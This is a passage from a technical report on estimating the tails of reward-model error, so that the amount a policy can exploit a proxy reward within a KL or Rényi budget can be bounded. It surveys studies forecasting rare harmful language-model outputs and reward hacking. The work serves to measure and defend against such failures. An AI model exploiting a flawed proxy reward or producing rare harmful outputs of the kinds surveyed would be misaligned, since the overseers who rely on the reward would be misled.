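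### Choosing the threshold

Raising the threshold makes the shape of the excesses depend less on the middle of the distribution, but it also leaves fewer excesses, which makes the estimate less precise. The table shows this trade-off for 10,000 standard normal errors, with ξ chosen to match the mean and variance of the excesses.

| Share of errors above the threshold | Excesses | ξ | Standard error | Implied ceiling (points) |
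|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | −0.16 | 0.03 | 4.7 |
| 2% | 200 | −0.11 | 0.06 | 5.9 |
| 0.1% | 10 | −0.07 | 0.30 | 7.6 |

Normal errors have no maximum, yet the estimate of ξ in the first row is more than five standard errors below zero, which implies that no error can exceed about 4.7 points. This implied ceiling also rises with the threshold. An implied ceiling therefore cannot replace an error ceiling that the developer has established from the scoring rules.

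Two plots help with choosing the threshold. Under a generalized Pareto distribution, the mean excess over a threshold is linear in the threshold, with slope ξ/(1 − ξ), so the developer can look for the point above which the plot becomes straight. The developer can also plot the fitted ξ against the threshold and look for a range where it stays constant. Both methods leave room for judgement, and a developer who tries several thresholds and reports one with a negative ξ has selected the result. Fixing the rule for choosing the threshold before looking at the errors avoids this.

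The standard error is also too small when the sample includes several responses to the same prompt. At the design effect of 4.7 implied by Xin's data, 200 excesses would be equivalent to about 43 independent ones, and the standard error for a shape parameter near zero would be 0.15 instead of 0.07.

### The Hill estimator

Many analysts of heavy tails use the Hill estimator, which needs no numerical fitting. Sort the errors from largest to smallest, take the k largest, divide each by the next one down the list (the (k + 1)th largest), and average the logarithms of these ratios:

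ξ̂ = (1/k) × the sum of ln(e₍ᵢ₎/e₍ₖ₊₁₎), for i from 1 to k.

If the tail is a power law, this estimate converges to the true ξ, with a standard error of about ξ/√k. But every ratio is at least 1, so in practice the estimate is positive whatever the tail. For the 200 largest of 10,000 standard normal errors, it is about 0.16, with a standard error of 0.011 by the usual formula. Taken literally, these figures would be overwhelming evidence of a power law, even though the normal distribution has a light tail.

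How the Hill estimate changes as it uses fewer of the largest errors is more informative than any single value. With normal errors, the estimate falls from 0.16 for the 200 largest to about 0.08 for the ten largest, and it would approach zero as the sample grew, whereas with a power law it levels off at a positive value. But ten errors are too few to distinguish a slow decline from a small positive limit, so the Hill estimator can support a claim that the tail is heavy but cannot by itself show that it is light.

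The Hill estimate also depends on where the scale has its zero. Adding 5 points to every error leaves the shape of the tail and the generalized Pareto estimate of ξ unchanged, but lowers the Hill estimate for the normal errors from 0.16 to 0.05. A reward model trained on comparisons has an arbitrary additive constant for each prompt, so a developer should fix those constants before using the Hill estimator.

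"Heavy" can have a different meaning when scores have a maximum. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) estimate a Hill-type index κ for each prompt to decide how aggressively to select high-scoring responses. Their rewards lie between 0 and 1, and they model the share of responses within a distance d of the maximum as d^(1/κ). They call the tail heavy when κ is large, which means that many responses score close to 1. M(λ) is finite for every κ, so κ cannot be used to determine the sign of ξ.

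### Probability plots and log-survival plots

A normal probability plot shows the sorted errors against the values expected from a normal sample of the same size. The points lie near a straight line if the errors are normal and curve upwards at the right if the tail is heavier. An upward curve doesn't imply that M is infinite, because exponential errors also produce one and their M is finite for small positive t. An exponential plot of the excesses is more relevant, because points that keep rising above the line indicate a tail heavier than exponential.

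The log-survival plot is the easiest to connect with M. It plots ln S(x) against x, where S(x) is the share of errors above x. M(λ) is finite when λ is below the limit of −ln S(x)/x as x grows and infinite when λ is above it, so the plot's eventual steepness is the upper limit on usable λ.

For standard normal errors, the slope is −2.2 between the top 10% and the top 1%, −3.0 between 1% and 0.1%, and −3.7 between 0.1% and 0.01%. It keeps getting steeper, so every λ is usable. If the share above x is 1/x³, the slopes over the same ranges are −0.9, −0.4 and −0.2, and they approach zero.

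These differences are harder to see in a sample than in the true curves, because the last few points are very uncertain. In 95% of samples of 10,000, the true share of outputs above the largest recorded error is between one in 400,000 and one in 2,700. A straight line drawn through the end of the plot can therefore be badly wrong even if the tail is exactly exponential.

### When the sample contains two kinds of failure

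All these methods assume that errors beyond the sample come from the same source as the largest errors in it. The invented accusation violates that assumption. In the 90% of samples that contain no accusation, the threshold fit describes the ordinary errors. It gives a ξ of about −0.1 and implies a maximum error near 6 points, but the true maximum is effectively 20.

If the sample contains one accusation, its excess of 18 points raises the fitted ξ to roughly 0.15, because such a large excess would be very improbable under a light tail. The bound at 2 nats is then infinite. So the developer would typically get either a bound of about 2 points or no bound, depending on one summary, when the true bound is 4.6.

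Two common kinds of failure can cause the same problem without any single freakish output. Yano and colleagues study the scores of correct and incorrect answers as two normal distributions, and show that the wider one eventually supplies the highest scores even if its mean is lower. Equating the typical maxima gives the sample size at which this happens:

n* = exp((μ₁ − μ₂)²/(2(σ₂ − σ₁)²)),

where μ₁ is the higher mean and σ₂ the larger standard deviation. The same calculation applies to errors. Suppose half of the summaries have errors with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the other half a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.2. Then n* is about 270,000. With 10,000 labels, most of the largest errors come from the first group, so a tail fit mainly describes that group. But the second group contributes more to M(λ) once λ exceeds 4.5.

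Fitting each kind of error separately helps if the developer can tell the kinds apart, for example by marking invented facts separately from poor style, but it doesn't help with a kind that nobody has seen.

### Forecasts of rare language-model behaviour

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) test tail extrapolation on language models in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They use a small evaluation set to estimate how dangerous the worst of many thousand queries, a much larger set, will be. For each query they measure the elicitation probability p, the chance that the model's response shows some unwanted behaviour, and convert it into the score −ln(−ln p). They plot the log-survival function of the scores, fit a straight line to the ten highest scores by least squares, and extend the line. This amounts to assuming ξ = 0 for the tail of the score distribution.

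In the main test by Jones and colleagues, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemicals and biological substances, asking for instructions to make it. For four Claude models, the researchers used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, and 72% of forecasts were within one order. Forecasts from a normal distribution fitted to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders.

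The line through the ten highest scores also underestimated less often, 34% of the time compared with 72% for the normal fit. The difference in average error was largest for forecasts of how often a query would exceed a given elicitation probability, where the line was off by about 0.8 orders of magnitude and the normal fit by 3.3 to 4.0. This supports fitting the tail separately, because a model of the whole distribution takes its shape mainly from ordinary queries.

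Forecasting one high quantile is easier than bounding M(λ). The deployments were at most 1,000 times as large as the evaluation sets, so the fitted line had to hold only over that range, whereas M(λ) depends on the entire upper tail. An exponential scale β estimated from ten points also has a standard error of at least about 32%, and M(λ) is finite only for λ below 1/β. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts are sensitive to the choice of evaluation set, which may be too small to show the extreme tail, and they list uncertainty estimates as future work.

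Schwarzer and Niekum then found a case where the forecasts fail consistently. They took real user prompts marked as toxic and scored each one by the probability that the model's response begins with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven models tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

They divide the forecast error into random variation from the ranks of the highest scores and two systematic effects. The forecast is too high if the tail is lighter than exponential and too low if it is heavier. It is also too low if the evaluation set lacks a rare and dangerous kind of prompt. In one of their experiments, specially optimized attacks make up 0.32% of prompts, so an evaluation set of 44 prompts contains none about 87% of the time.

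They fix this by fine-tuning the model until its tail follows the line. This reduced the squared forecast error on new prompts by a factor of about 60 in a game where the model has to keep a password secret. An intervention designed to change the model as little as possible reduced the error by a factor of 3.2 on the toxic prompts. The training needs examples of the rare kind of prompt, so it cannot straighten the part of a tail that nobody has sampled.

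In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimated how often a small language model would rank a given token first on inputs drawn at random from a specified distribution. To check their estimates, they measured the true frequencies by running each model on 2³² (about 4 billion) inputs. They then selected tokens with frequencies between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could use only about 65,000 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of these tokens even once.

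One of their extrapolation methods fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score. Another splits each internal activation of the model into two uncorrelated parts and recombines parts from different inputs as if they were independent, which turns n inputs into n² artificial ones. They compared both methods with importance sampling, which uses inputs more likely to produce the token. The table gives the average loss (lower is better).

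| Method | 1-layer model | 2-layer model | 4-layer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Normal fit to the score gap | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Recombined activations | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Better of two importance-sampling methods | 1.37 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The loss is p/q − ln(p/q) − 1 for a true probability p and an estimate q. An estimate ten times too low gives a loss of 6.7, while one ten times too high gives 1.4. This heavier penalty on underestimates suits safety work. By this measure, the normal fit was barely better than ignoring the data. The results also somewhat overstate the methods' accuracy, because Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's outputs using the true probabilities of other tokens. A developer estimating proxy error has no true tail frequencies to calibrate against.

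The recombination method improved with more samples but levelled off at a worse performance than importance sampling, so its independence assumption was at fault. On the same benchmark, Parulekar and Liu (2026) found in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that recombination overestimates the rarest probabilities most, while importance-sampling estimates often fall to zero for those tokens. Their method fits a distribution to the activations and simulates rare events from it. In tuning, a normal distribution had a median loss 5.1 times that of a heavier-tailed Student-t distribution. The Student-t still produced some severe underestimates, which they traced to a mismatch between the fitted and actual tails.

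The top-ranked method depended on how errors were penalized. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, Parulekar and Liu's method did better than recombination on two of the three models and about equally well on the third. Recombination did better when underestimates were penalized much more heavily, because its estimates were usually too high. When bounding B(D), an underestimate can lead someone to approve an unsafe KL budget, so a method that tends to overestimate may be preferable to one that is more accurate on average.

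Much of the later work samples the rare behaviour more often instead of extrapolating. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses deliberately unsafe versions of a model to find harmful outputs and reweights them. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) moves through increasingly severe behaviours in stages and estimates the probability of extremely long responses with as few as 200 evaluations.

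### What to do if the fitted tail is heavy

If ξ is clearly positive and the developer has no ceiling on the proxy error, a KL budget does not limit exploitation, however small the budget is, because Kwa and colleagues' result applies to every KL divergence above zero. The developer can instead clip the reward and set a floor on the true value, cap how much more likely training can make any output, or use a distance between policies that penalizes such increases more heavily than KL divergence does.

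Rényi divergence does the last of these. For an order α above 1, it is

D_α(π‖π0) = (1/(α − 1)) × ln(average of (π/π0)^α under π0).

The Rényi divergence of order α approaches the KL divergence as α approaches 1 and never decreases as α grows. In the earlier power-law example, the policy that made errors above 1,000 points more common had a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats but an order-2 Rényi divergence of 11.5 nats. With the threshold at a million points, the KL divergence was 0.0003 nats, but the order-2 Rényi divergence was 18.4 nats.

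*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this divergence to obtain a finite guarantee when M(λ) is infinite. The guarantee assumes that the share of rewards more than x from the mean falls at least as fast as exp(−(x/K)^θ), up to a constant factor, where K is a scale and θ is the tail parameter. Normal tails have θ = 2, exponential tails have θ = 1, and tails with θ below 1 are heavy. The rise in mean reward is then at most C·(2^(1/θ)·(D_α + c)^(1/θ) + 2), where c depends on α and θ, and C is large enough that the average of exp((|r − mean|/C)^θ) under the reference policy is at most 2. The same result applies to proxy error. The developer still has to estimate θ, and power-law tails violate the assumption for every θ. Establishing C also requires an upper limit on an exponential average. This is the original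 problem in a milder form, because θ is below 1.

For moderate budgets, a simpler inequality may give a better limit. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the mean error rises by at most

σ × √(exp(D₂) − 1),

where σ is the standard deviation of the error under the reference policy and D₂ is the order-2 divergence. Hsu and colleagues use a closely related term in their analysis of response selection. Suppose the share of errors above x is exp(−√x), so θ is 1/2 and σ is 4.5 points. At D₂ = 2 nats, this inequality limits the rise to 11.3 points, while Zhang and colleagues' theorem gives more than 180. Their limit grows only like D₂² and becomes the better one at large budgets.

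The inequality also covers power laws with ξ below 1/2, whose variance is finite. For the power law in which the share above x is 1/x³, an order-2 budget of 2 nats limits the rise to 2.2 points, while no KL budget limits it. Higher orders allow heavier tails. The developer has to estimate σ instead of M(λ), and unseen errors affect σ much less. After 10,000 clean labels, errors of up to 20 points that the sample missed can add at most 0.12 to the average squared error, at 95% confidence. Without a ceiling on the size of errors, samples alone cannot bound σ, just as they cannot bound an ordinary mean.

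A developer who switches to this guarantee also has to control the Rényi divergence during training, since a small KL divergence does not imply a small Rényi divergence. Zhang and colleagues tested such training on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, after stretching the proxy scores to make their tail heavier. With a KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed, whereas with Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10 it usually rose and levelled off. Part of the improvement may come from a stronger penalty rather than a better-shaped one, because they gave every penalty the same weight and the Rényi divergence is never smaller than the KL divergence.

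## Drawing samples where large errors are likely

A developer can collect labels from the tail instead of extrapolating it. Since only the labels are expensive, the developer can generate many summaries, have the editor label mainly those most likely to have large errors, and correct for this selection when estimating M(λ).

### Labelling suspicious outputs more densely

Stratified sampling divides the outputs into groups, called strata, according to something the developer can compute for every output, such as the proxy score. If stratum h contains a share aₕ of the reference policy's outputs, then

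M(λ) = the sum over strata of aₕ × (average of exp(λe) within stratum h).

The editor marks a random sample from each stratum, and the developer puts the sample averages into this formula. The shares aₕ come from the unlabelled outputs. Each sample average is unbiased for its stratum, so the estimate of M(λ) is unbiased for any division of the labels among the strata that the developer fixes in advance.

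In the earlier example, one summary in 100,000 contains an invented accusation with an error of 20 points, and the other errors are standard normal. Suppose the developer runs a classifier that takes little compute and flags every summary that accuses a named person of a crime. It flags one summary in 1,000, including all the invented accusations, so one flagged summary in 100 contains an invention. The developer generates five million summaries, and the editor marks 5,000 flagged ones and 5,000 others. About 50 of these 10,000 summaries contain inventions. At a budget of 2 nats, the estimated bound is about 4.6 points, the true value, with a standard error of 0.06. With 10,000 summaries chosen at random, the plug-in bound was about 2.0 points in 90% of samples and 5.8 in most of the rest.

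The weights are essential because half of the labels come from a thousandth of the outputs. A plain average of all 10,000 labels would count the flagged summaries 500 times too heavily.

The variance of a stratified estimate is the sum of aₕ²σₕ²/nₕ, where σₕ is the standard deviation of exp(λe) in stratum h and nₕ is the number of labels there. It is smallest when nₕ is proportional to aₕσₕ. In the example, that rule gives 84% of the labels to the flagged summaries. However, the developer does not know σₕ beforehand and may estimate it badly from a small pilot sample. A pilot of 100 flagged summaries has a 37% chance of containing no invention. In that case, the two strata would look equally variable, so the rule would give the flagged one only 0.1% of the remaining labels.

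In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested such choices on three sets of human preferences and on 19 question-answering systems. They recommend starting with ten score strata and labelling each in proportion to its size. Unequal allocation sometimes did much better, but it increased the error when human judgements varied widely among items with confident automatic scores. Allocations learned from a pilot and pulled towards the score-based ones beat the purely score-based allocation for 17 of the 19 systems. But when the pilot labels were reused in the final estimate, ordinary 95% intervals covered the true value only 88% to 94% of the time.

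Those experiments estimated averages of outcomes between 0 and 1, so no stratum could have a standard deviation above 0.5. In the accusation example, exp(λe) varies about 5,000 times as much in one stratum as in the other. Proportional allocation would put about ten of the 10,000 labels on flagged summaries, so a developer estimating M(λ) has to give them more than their proportional share. A split fixed in advance, such as half and half, is safer than one based on a small pilot.

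### Importance sampling with a guess at the error

Importance sampling replaces the strata with a continuous reweighting. Let g(y) be a cheap guess at the error of output y. It could be the proxy score, the disagreement among several reward models, or the gap between the proxy and a stronger gold model. The developer draws outputs from

q(y) = π0(y)·exp(s·g(y))/Z,

where s sets the strength of the reweighting and Z is the average of exp(s·g) under the reference policy. To recover M(λ), multiply and divide each term of the average by q(y):

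M(λ) = the sum of π0(y)·exp(λe(y)) = the sum of q(y)·(π0(y)/q(y))·exp(λe(y)).

The ratio π0(y)/q(y) is Z·exp(−s·g(y)), so

M(λ) = Z × (average of exp(λe − s·g) over outputs drawn from q).

Z does not involve the error, so estimating it requires no labels. The editor marks only the outputs drawn from q. The average of exp(λe − s·g) over those outputs varies little if s·g rises and falls with λe. If s·g equalled λe, every term in the average would be 1 and M(λ) would equal Z.

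Suppose e and g are both standard normal with correlation ρ. The relative variance of the estimate, per label, is then

exp(λ²(1 − ρ²) + (λρ − s)²) − 1.

The formula's value is smallest at s = λρ. At s = 0, which is plain sampling, it equals exp(λ²) − 1. Chatterjee and Diaconis's rule explains the improvement, because the KL divergence of πλ from the sampling distribution is D with plain sampling and D(1 − ρ²) with the best s.

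The table applies this to a budget of 8 nats, where the best λ is 4 and the true bound is 4 points.

| Correlation between g and e | Remaining divergence (nats) | Labels for a 10% standard error in M(4) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain sampling) | 8 | 890 million |
| 0.5 | 6 | 16 million |
| 0.71 | 4 | 300,000 |
| 0.9 | 1.5 | 2,000 |
| 0.95 | 0.8 | 380 |

With 1,000 labels from plain sampling, the budget exceeds ln 1,000, so the plug-in bound is the largest error in the sample, 3.2 points on average. If the 1,000 labelled outputs are instead drawn from q and the correlation is 0.9, the standard error of M(4) is 14%, which moves the bound by only 0.035 points. About 22% of these outputs have errors above 4 points, compared with one in 32,000 under the reference policy. The same labels can be used to estimate M(λ) at smaller λ, with a standard error of 23% at λ = 2, so the developer can search for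 the λ that gives the lowest bound.

A correlation of 0.9 with the error is hard to achieve with an easily computed guess. If the error and the true value are independent and have the same standard deviation, the proxy score has a correlation of 0.71 with the error. If the true value has twice the standard deviation of the error, the correlation is only 0.45, and a high score mostly indicates a good summary.

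### How to draw the outputs

The simplest way to sample from q is to generate a large pool of outputs from the reference policy, compute g for each, and pick outputs with probability proportional to exp(s·g). The pool's sampling error then carries over to the estimate. For a 10% standard error at 8 nats, the pool must contain at least 890 million outputs, the number plain sampling would need, although the editor marks only a few thousand of them.

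In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) replace the pool with a Markov chain, a sequence of texts each made by modifying the one before. At each step they cut the current text at some point, let the model write a new ending, and accept or reject the result by a rule that favours higher scores. After enough steps, the chain produces texts with the probabilities given by q. They ran chains at increasing strengths and combined the samples, which also gives Z at each strength.

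They tested this by estimating how often a small language model that writes children's stories produces text that is hard to read. Using about as many generated tokens as 4.2 million ordinary stories contain, they estimated probabilities orders of magnitude below what ordinary sampling could measure. But doubling the length of the chains still changed some tail estimates by nearly 100%. They reweighted by the readability formula itself, and suggest using a correlated score that is easier to obtain when the quantity of interest is hard to obtain, such as an editor's judgement.

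Another option is to sample from a modified language model. Both models assign a probability to every token, so the developer can compute the ratio π0(y)/q(y) exactly as a product of token ratios. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* shifts a model's internal activations towards harmful answers, and matches the estimates from plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities near one in 10,000.

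In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) instead train the model's weights to make the rare event common. On GPT-2 Small, for events rarer than one in ten million, 128 samples from the trained model gave estimates usually within 1.2 orders of magnitude of the truth. In their tests, the Markov-chain method never produced an event rarer than about one in 100,000, because small changes to a text seldom lead to an isolated kind of failure.

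The exploitation bound depends on the frequency only through its logarithm, so a frequency estimate that is off by 1.2 orders of magnitude can still be useful. If a developer misjudged the frequency of the invented accusation by that much, a factor of 16, the bound at 2 nats would be 3.7 or 6.1 points instead of 4.6. Even 3.7 is much closer to 4.6 than the 2.0 points from a typical plain sample.

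### Errors that the guess does not flag

Importance sampling can make an unflagged error harder to find. In the normal example with a correlation of 0.9, the best s is 3.6 and Z is about 650. Importance sampling is therefore about 650 times less likely than plain sampling to select an output with an average guess, g = 0. If g is close to average for the invented accusation, the developer will almost certainly miss it, and the labels will give a precise estimate that omits it.

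A partial remedy is to draw half of the outputs from the reference policy and half from q, and to weight each output by its probability under the reference policy divided by its probability under this mixture. No weight can exceed 2, and the estimate needs at most about twice as many labels as sampling from q alone. An unflagged error is about half as likely to appear as in a sample of the same size from the reference policy alone. The limit of 2 requires choosing between the two sources once per output. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* instead mixes the two models at every token, which keeps every weight finite, but the largest possible weight grows exponentially with the length of the text.

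Yang and colleagues separate the variance into two parts. For an event of probability μ, and n samples of which a share r show the event on average, the variance is

(μ²/n) × ((1 − r)/r + χ²/r).

The first part falls as the event becomes more common in the sample. In the second, χ² measures how unevenly the sampling distribution covers the different ways the event can happen. A guess that flags too many outputs wastes some labels, while one that overlooks part of the event leaves a few outputs with enormous weights. The authors therefore want the guess to catch every kind of failure, even if it also raises many false alarms. They warn that the weights in the sample cannot guarantee that the sampling distribution covers outputs that never appeared in it.

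Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, tested two existing methods on a broader failure than the one they were set up for. They prepared the methods to estimate how often a story model writes very toxic stories, then lowered the toxicity threshold and reused the same samples. The estimates for the broader event were about 60% too low.

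Their own method keeps a population of half-written texts. At intervals it groups them, copies those in rare groups, drops some from common ones, and adjusts the weights so that every group keeps its total probability. The estimate is unbiased for any grouping, and for the broader event it was within 2% when the groups came from the model's internal representations. Individual estimates can still vary widely. In another test, where the true probability was about one in 80,000, the estimates averaged almost exactly that over 40 runs, but their standard deviation was larger than the true probability.

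No choice of g removes the earlier limit on what N labels can establish. If the reference policy's outputs are divided into 20,000 equally probable groups, then however a developer chooses 10,000 outputs to label, they come from at most 10,000 groups. At least one group therefore has a 50% or greater chance of containing no labelled outputs. If every output in that group has an error of 20 points, a policy within ln 20,000, or 9.9 nats, of the reference policy can produce only outputs with that error. Directed sampling therefore gives a better upper bound only if the developer knows something about where errors can occur.

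Suppose the developer can establish that no unflagged summary has an error above 5 points. Then only the flagged summaries, one in a thousand, can have errors up to the 20-point ceiling. If the developer labels 5,000 flagged summaries and finds no error near 20 points, such errors occur in at most 0.06% of flagged summaries, or 0.00006% of all summaries, at 95% confidence. If the developer instead labels 10,000 summaries chosen at random and finds no such error, the limit is 0.03% of all summaries, 500 times as high.

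### Integrating along a path of tilted policies

The derivative of ψ at any point t is the mean error under the tilted distribution πₜ, and ψ(0) is zero. Hence

ψ(λ) = the integral from 0 to λ of (mean error under πₜ) dt.

Physicists call this thermodynamic integration. It replaces the average of an exponential with several ordinary averages, each from a different distribution. In practice, one evaluates the mean at a series of points and adds up the area under the curve, as *The Controlled Thermodynamic Integral for Bayesian Model Comparison* (2014) describes. *Estimating optimal PAC-Bayes bounds with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (2023) uses the same identity to compute a constant needed for bounds on how well a trained model generalizes.

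For standard normal errors, the mean error under πₜ is t. Suppose a developer could sample from the tilted policies at t = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the editor marked 200 outputs from each. Each mean would have a standard error of 0.07 points. The area under straight lines joining the five means gives ψ(4) = 8, the true value, with a standard error of 0.13, which is about as good as importance sampling with a correlation of 0.9. Since ψ is convex, its slope never falls, so using the higher mean in each interval overestimates the area (10 here) and using the lower mean underestimates it (6).

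Sampling from πₜ is difficult because it requires the error of every output the sampler considers. Dorman and colleagues ran one chain for 40,000 steps at each of ten strengths. If an editor had to score every step, that chain would require 400,000 labels.

A developer would therefore have to substitute policies optimized for the proxy or for a gold model's estimate of the error. These are easy to produce. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that a variant of best-of-N selection with a random number of candidates comes very close to exact tilting by the proxy reward. But tilting by the proxy is not tilting by the error, and the identity behind the exploitation bound gives the cost of the substitution. For any policy π,

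ψ(λ) = λ × (mean error under π) − KL(π‖π0) + KL(π‖πλ).

*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) derives the same decomposition for policies trained with a KL penalty. The last term, the divergence of π from the ideal tilt, is unknown but never negative. The first two terms therefore give a lower bound on ψ(λ), and the gap is exactly that divergence.

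Suppose the proxy score has a correlation of 0.71 with the error. The best lower bound on ψ(4) from a proxy-tilted policy is then 4, half the true value. If we treat the proxy-tilted policies as the exact ones and integrate their mean errors, we get 5.7 instead of 8. With a budget of 8 nats, using this estimate at λ = 4 makes (D + ψ(λ))/λ equal to 3.4 points instead of 4. This mistake always makes the result too low, because a substitute with the same KL divergence as πₜ cannot have a higher mean error than πₜ.

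The path method is more useful for Z, the average of exp(s·g), because the computer can calculate g at every step. Intermediate distributions also make large values of s manageable, and *Complexity Analysis of Normalizing Constant Estimation* (2025) describes several ways to build them. The developer can integrate the mean of g up to the desired s without any labels, then use all the labels for the final average of exp(λe − s·g).

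### What a search for overrated outputs can prove

A developer can also search deliberately for outputs that the proxy overrates, by having people try to provoke them or by using an optimizer to look for texts with high scores. Every term in the average that defines M(λ) is positive, so a single output y that the search finds proves that

M(λ) ≥ π0(y)·exp(λe(y)), or ψ(λ) ≥ λe(y) + ln π0(y).

A language model makes this computable, because ln π0(y) is the sum of the log-probabilities of the tokens. (For summaries, the developer also has to add the log-probability of the article, or else apply the inequality to that article alone.)

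The bound from a single text is usually too weak to be useful. A 100-token summary may have a log-probability of about −100, so at λ = 2 the bound on ψ is positive only if the summary's error exceeds 50 points. Optimized texts can be far less probable. In Kwa and colleagues' search, the log-probability was about −1,340.

The bound becomes useful when the developer counts all texts with the same fault. Once a search has found an invented accusation, the developer can estimate how often the reference policy makes one in any wording. If the frequency is one in 100,000 and the error is 20 points, ψ(1) is at least 20 − 11.5 = 8.5, whereas the ordinary errors alone would give 0.5. A policy within 2 nats of the reference could make such an accusation 22% of the time, so B(2) is at least about 4.4 points, which is enough to reject the plug-in bound of 2.0.

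The frequency in that calculation is itself an estimate. However, stratified sampling and importance sampling give unbiased estimates of M(λ) that are never negative, because they sum only positive terms. By Markov's inequality, such an estimate has at most a 5% chance of exceeding 20 times the true value. Subtracting ln 20, or about 3 nats, from its logarithm therefore gives a 95% lower bound on ψ(λ), without any assumption about the tail.

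A search that finds no large errors gives no corresponding upper bound. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* put 313 harmful requests to several models. Llama-3.1-8B's single most predictable answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but at least one of 10,000 random answers was harmful for 74%. For another model, Phi-4, paraphrasing one request without changing its meaning raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%.

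A search is still worth running before labelling starts, because the developer can add each new kind of failure it finds to the guess g. The developer then has to draw fresh outputs for the estimate, since the outputs the search found are not a random sample from any known distribution.

### Predicting errors instead of labelling them

Prediction-powered inference combines many predictions with a few labels. Suppose a model predicts each summary's error as ê. The developer averages exp(λê) over a large unlabelled pool and then corrects that average with the labelled outputs:

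estimate of M(λ) = (pool average of exp(λê)) + (labelled average of exp(λe) − exp(λê)).

If the developer fits the predictor on separate labels, the estimate is unbiased no matter how poor the predictions are. Good predictions make the second term small and reduce the variance.

The saving can be large for an ordinary average, but it shrinks as λ grows. Suppose again that e and g are standard normal with a correlation of 0.9. Suppose also that the developer has an unlimited pool, labels on randomly chosen outputs, and the best possible prediction of exp(λe) from g.

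| λ | KL budget D (nats) | Variance removed by the predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 79% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 73% |
| 2 | 2 | 46% |
| 4 | 8 | 5% |

At λ = 4, importance sampling with the same guess reduces the variance by a factor of more than 400,000. With a random sample, the predictions remove so little variance because a small error in ê becomes a large error in exp(λê) for the outputs that dominate M(λ), and the sample contains almost none of those outputs to correct it.

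Accuracy on typical outputs helps even less when the largest errors come from a different kind of failure. Suppose a model predicts every ordinary error perfectly but predicts zero error for the invented accusations. At λ = 0.52, the best value for 2 nats, the accusations account for more than 99.99% of the variance of exp(λe). The predictor therefore removes less than 0.01% of the variance, even though it is correct for 99,999 of every 100,000 summaries.

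Active labelling addresses this by choosing which outputs to label. In *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) give each output its own probability of being labelled and divide its correction by that probability, which keeps the estimate unbiased. The best probability is proportional to the typical size of the prediction's mistake, which for M(λ) means the mistake in exp(λe), not in e. In the normal example, this rule amounts to importance sampling with s = λρ. The prediction then contributes nothing further, because its weighted value is the same for every output. Similarly, Liu, Zou and colleagues found that on real preference data, the best correction of this type reduced the mean squared error by only another 1% to 5% after ten-bin stratification.

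Dividing by the labelling probability is risky where the predictor is confidently wrong. When Li, Zrnic and Candès estimated a presidential candidate's approval rate with a poorly trained predictor, active labelling did worse than random labelling. They therefore blend the two rules, choosing the mix that minimizes the estimated variance while allowing for errors in that estimate. With enough data, the blend is at least as precise as either rule alone, provided the developer can estimate the size of the predictor's mistakes. In the comparison by Liu, Zou and colleagues, a version of this method beat random labelling within the same procedure for 18 of the 19 question-answering systems but beat simple proportional stratification for only four.

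*M-estimation under Two-Phase Multiwave Sampling with Applications to Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) notes that the best labelling probabilities also have to be estimated from the data, which complicates the error bars. This problem is more serious for M(λ), because the most important mistakes are on rare outputs. If no summary labelled so far contains an invented accusation, every estimated mistake is small, and the estimated variance gives the developer no reason to send the editor more summaries that might contain one.

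## What has been measured on language reward models

Researchers have studied the tails of several language reward models, but have mostly measured the tails of their scores rather than their errors. None of the five studies compared in the table estimates ψ(λ), the log-MGF of labelled errors under a reference policy.

| Study | What it measured | Source of the true value | Responses per pool | Logarithm of the pool size (nats) |
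|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues | Proxy scores | None | 16,000 generated texts in all | 9.7 |
| Gui and colleagues | Correctness at each score rank | Answer keys and code tests | 32 or 256 per prompt | 3.5 or 5.5 |
| Yano and colleagues | Scores of correct and incorrect answers | Correctness labels | 10,000 per problem | 9.2 |
| Hsu and colleagues | Proxy scores, with true values only for evaluation | Answer keys or another reward model | 4,096 per prompt | 8.3 |
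| Zhang and colleagues | Proxy scores of trained policies | Another reward model | 8 per prompt in training | 2.1 |

The last column is the KL budget at which a plug-in estimate from a single pool would equal the largest value in that pool.

### The scores of two open reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, Starling 7B and a 1.4-billion-parameter model built on the language model Pythia. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens with each. They also used Starling to score 16,000 texts of up to 133 tokens generated by Llama 7B-chat, a more realistic reference policy. All their results concern proxy scores.

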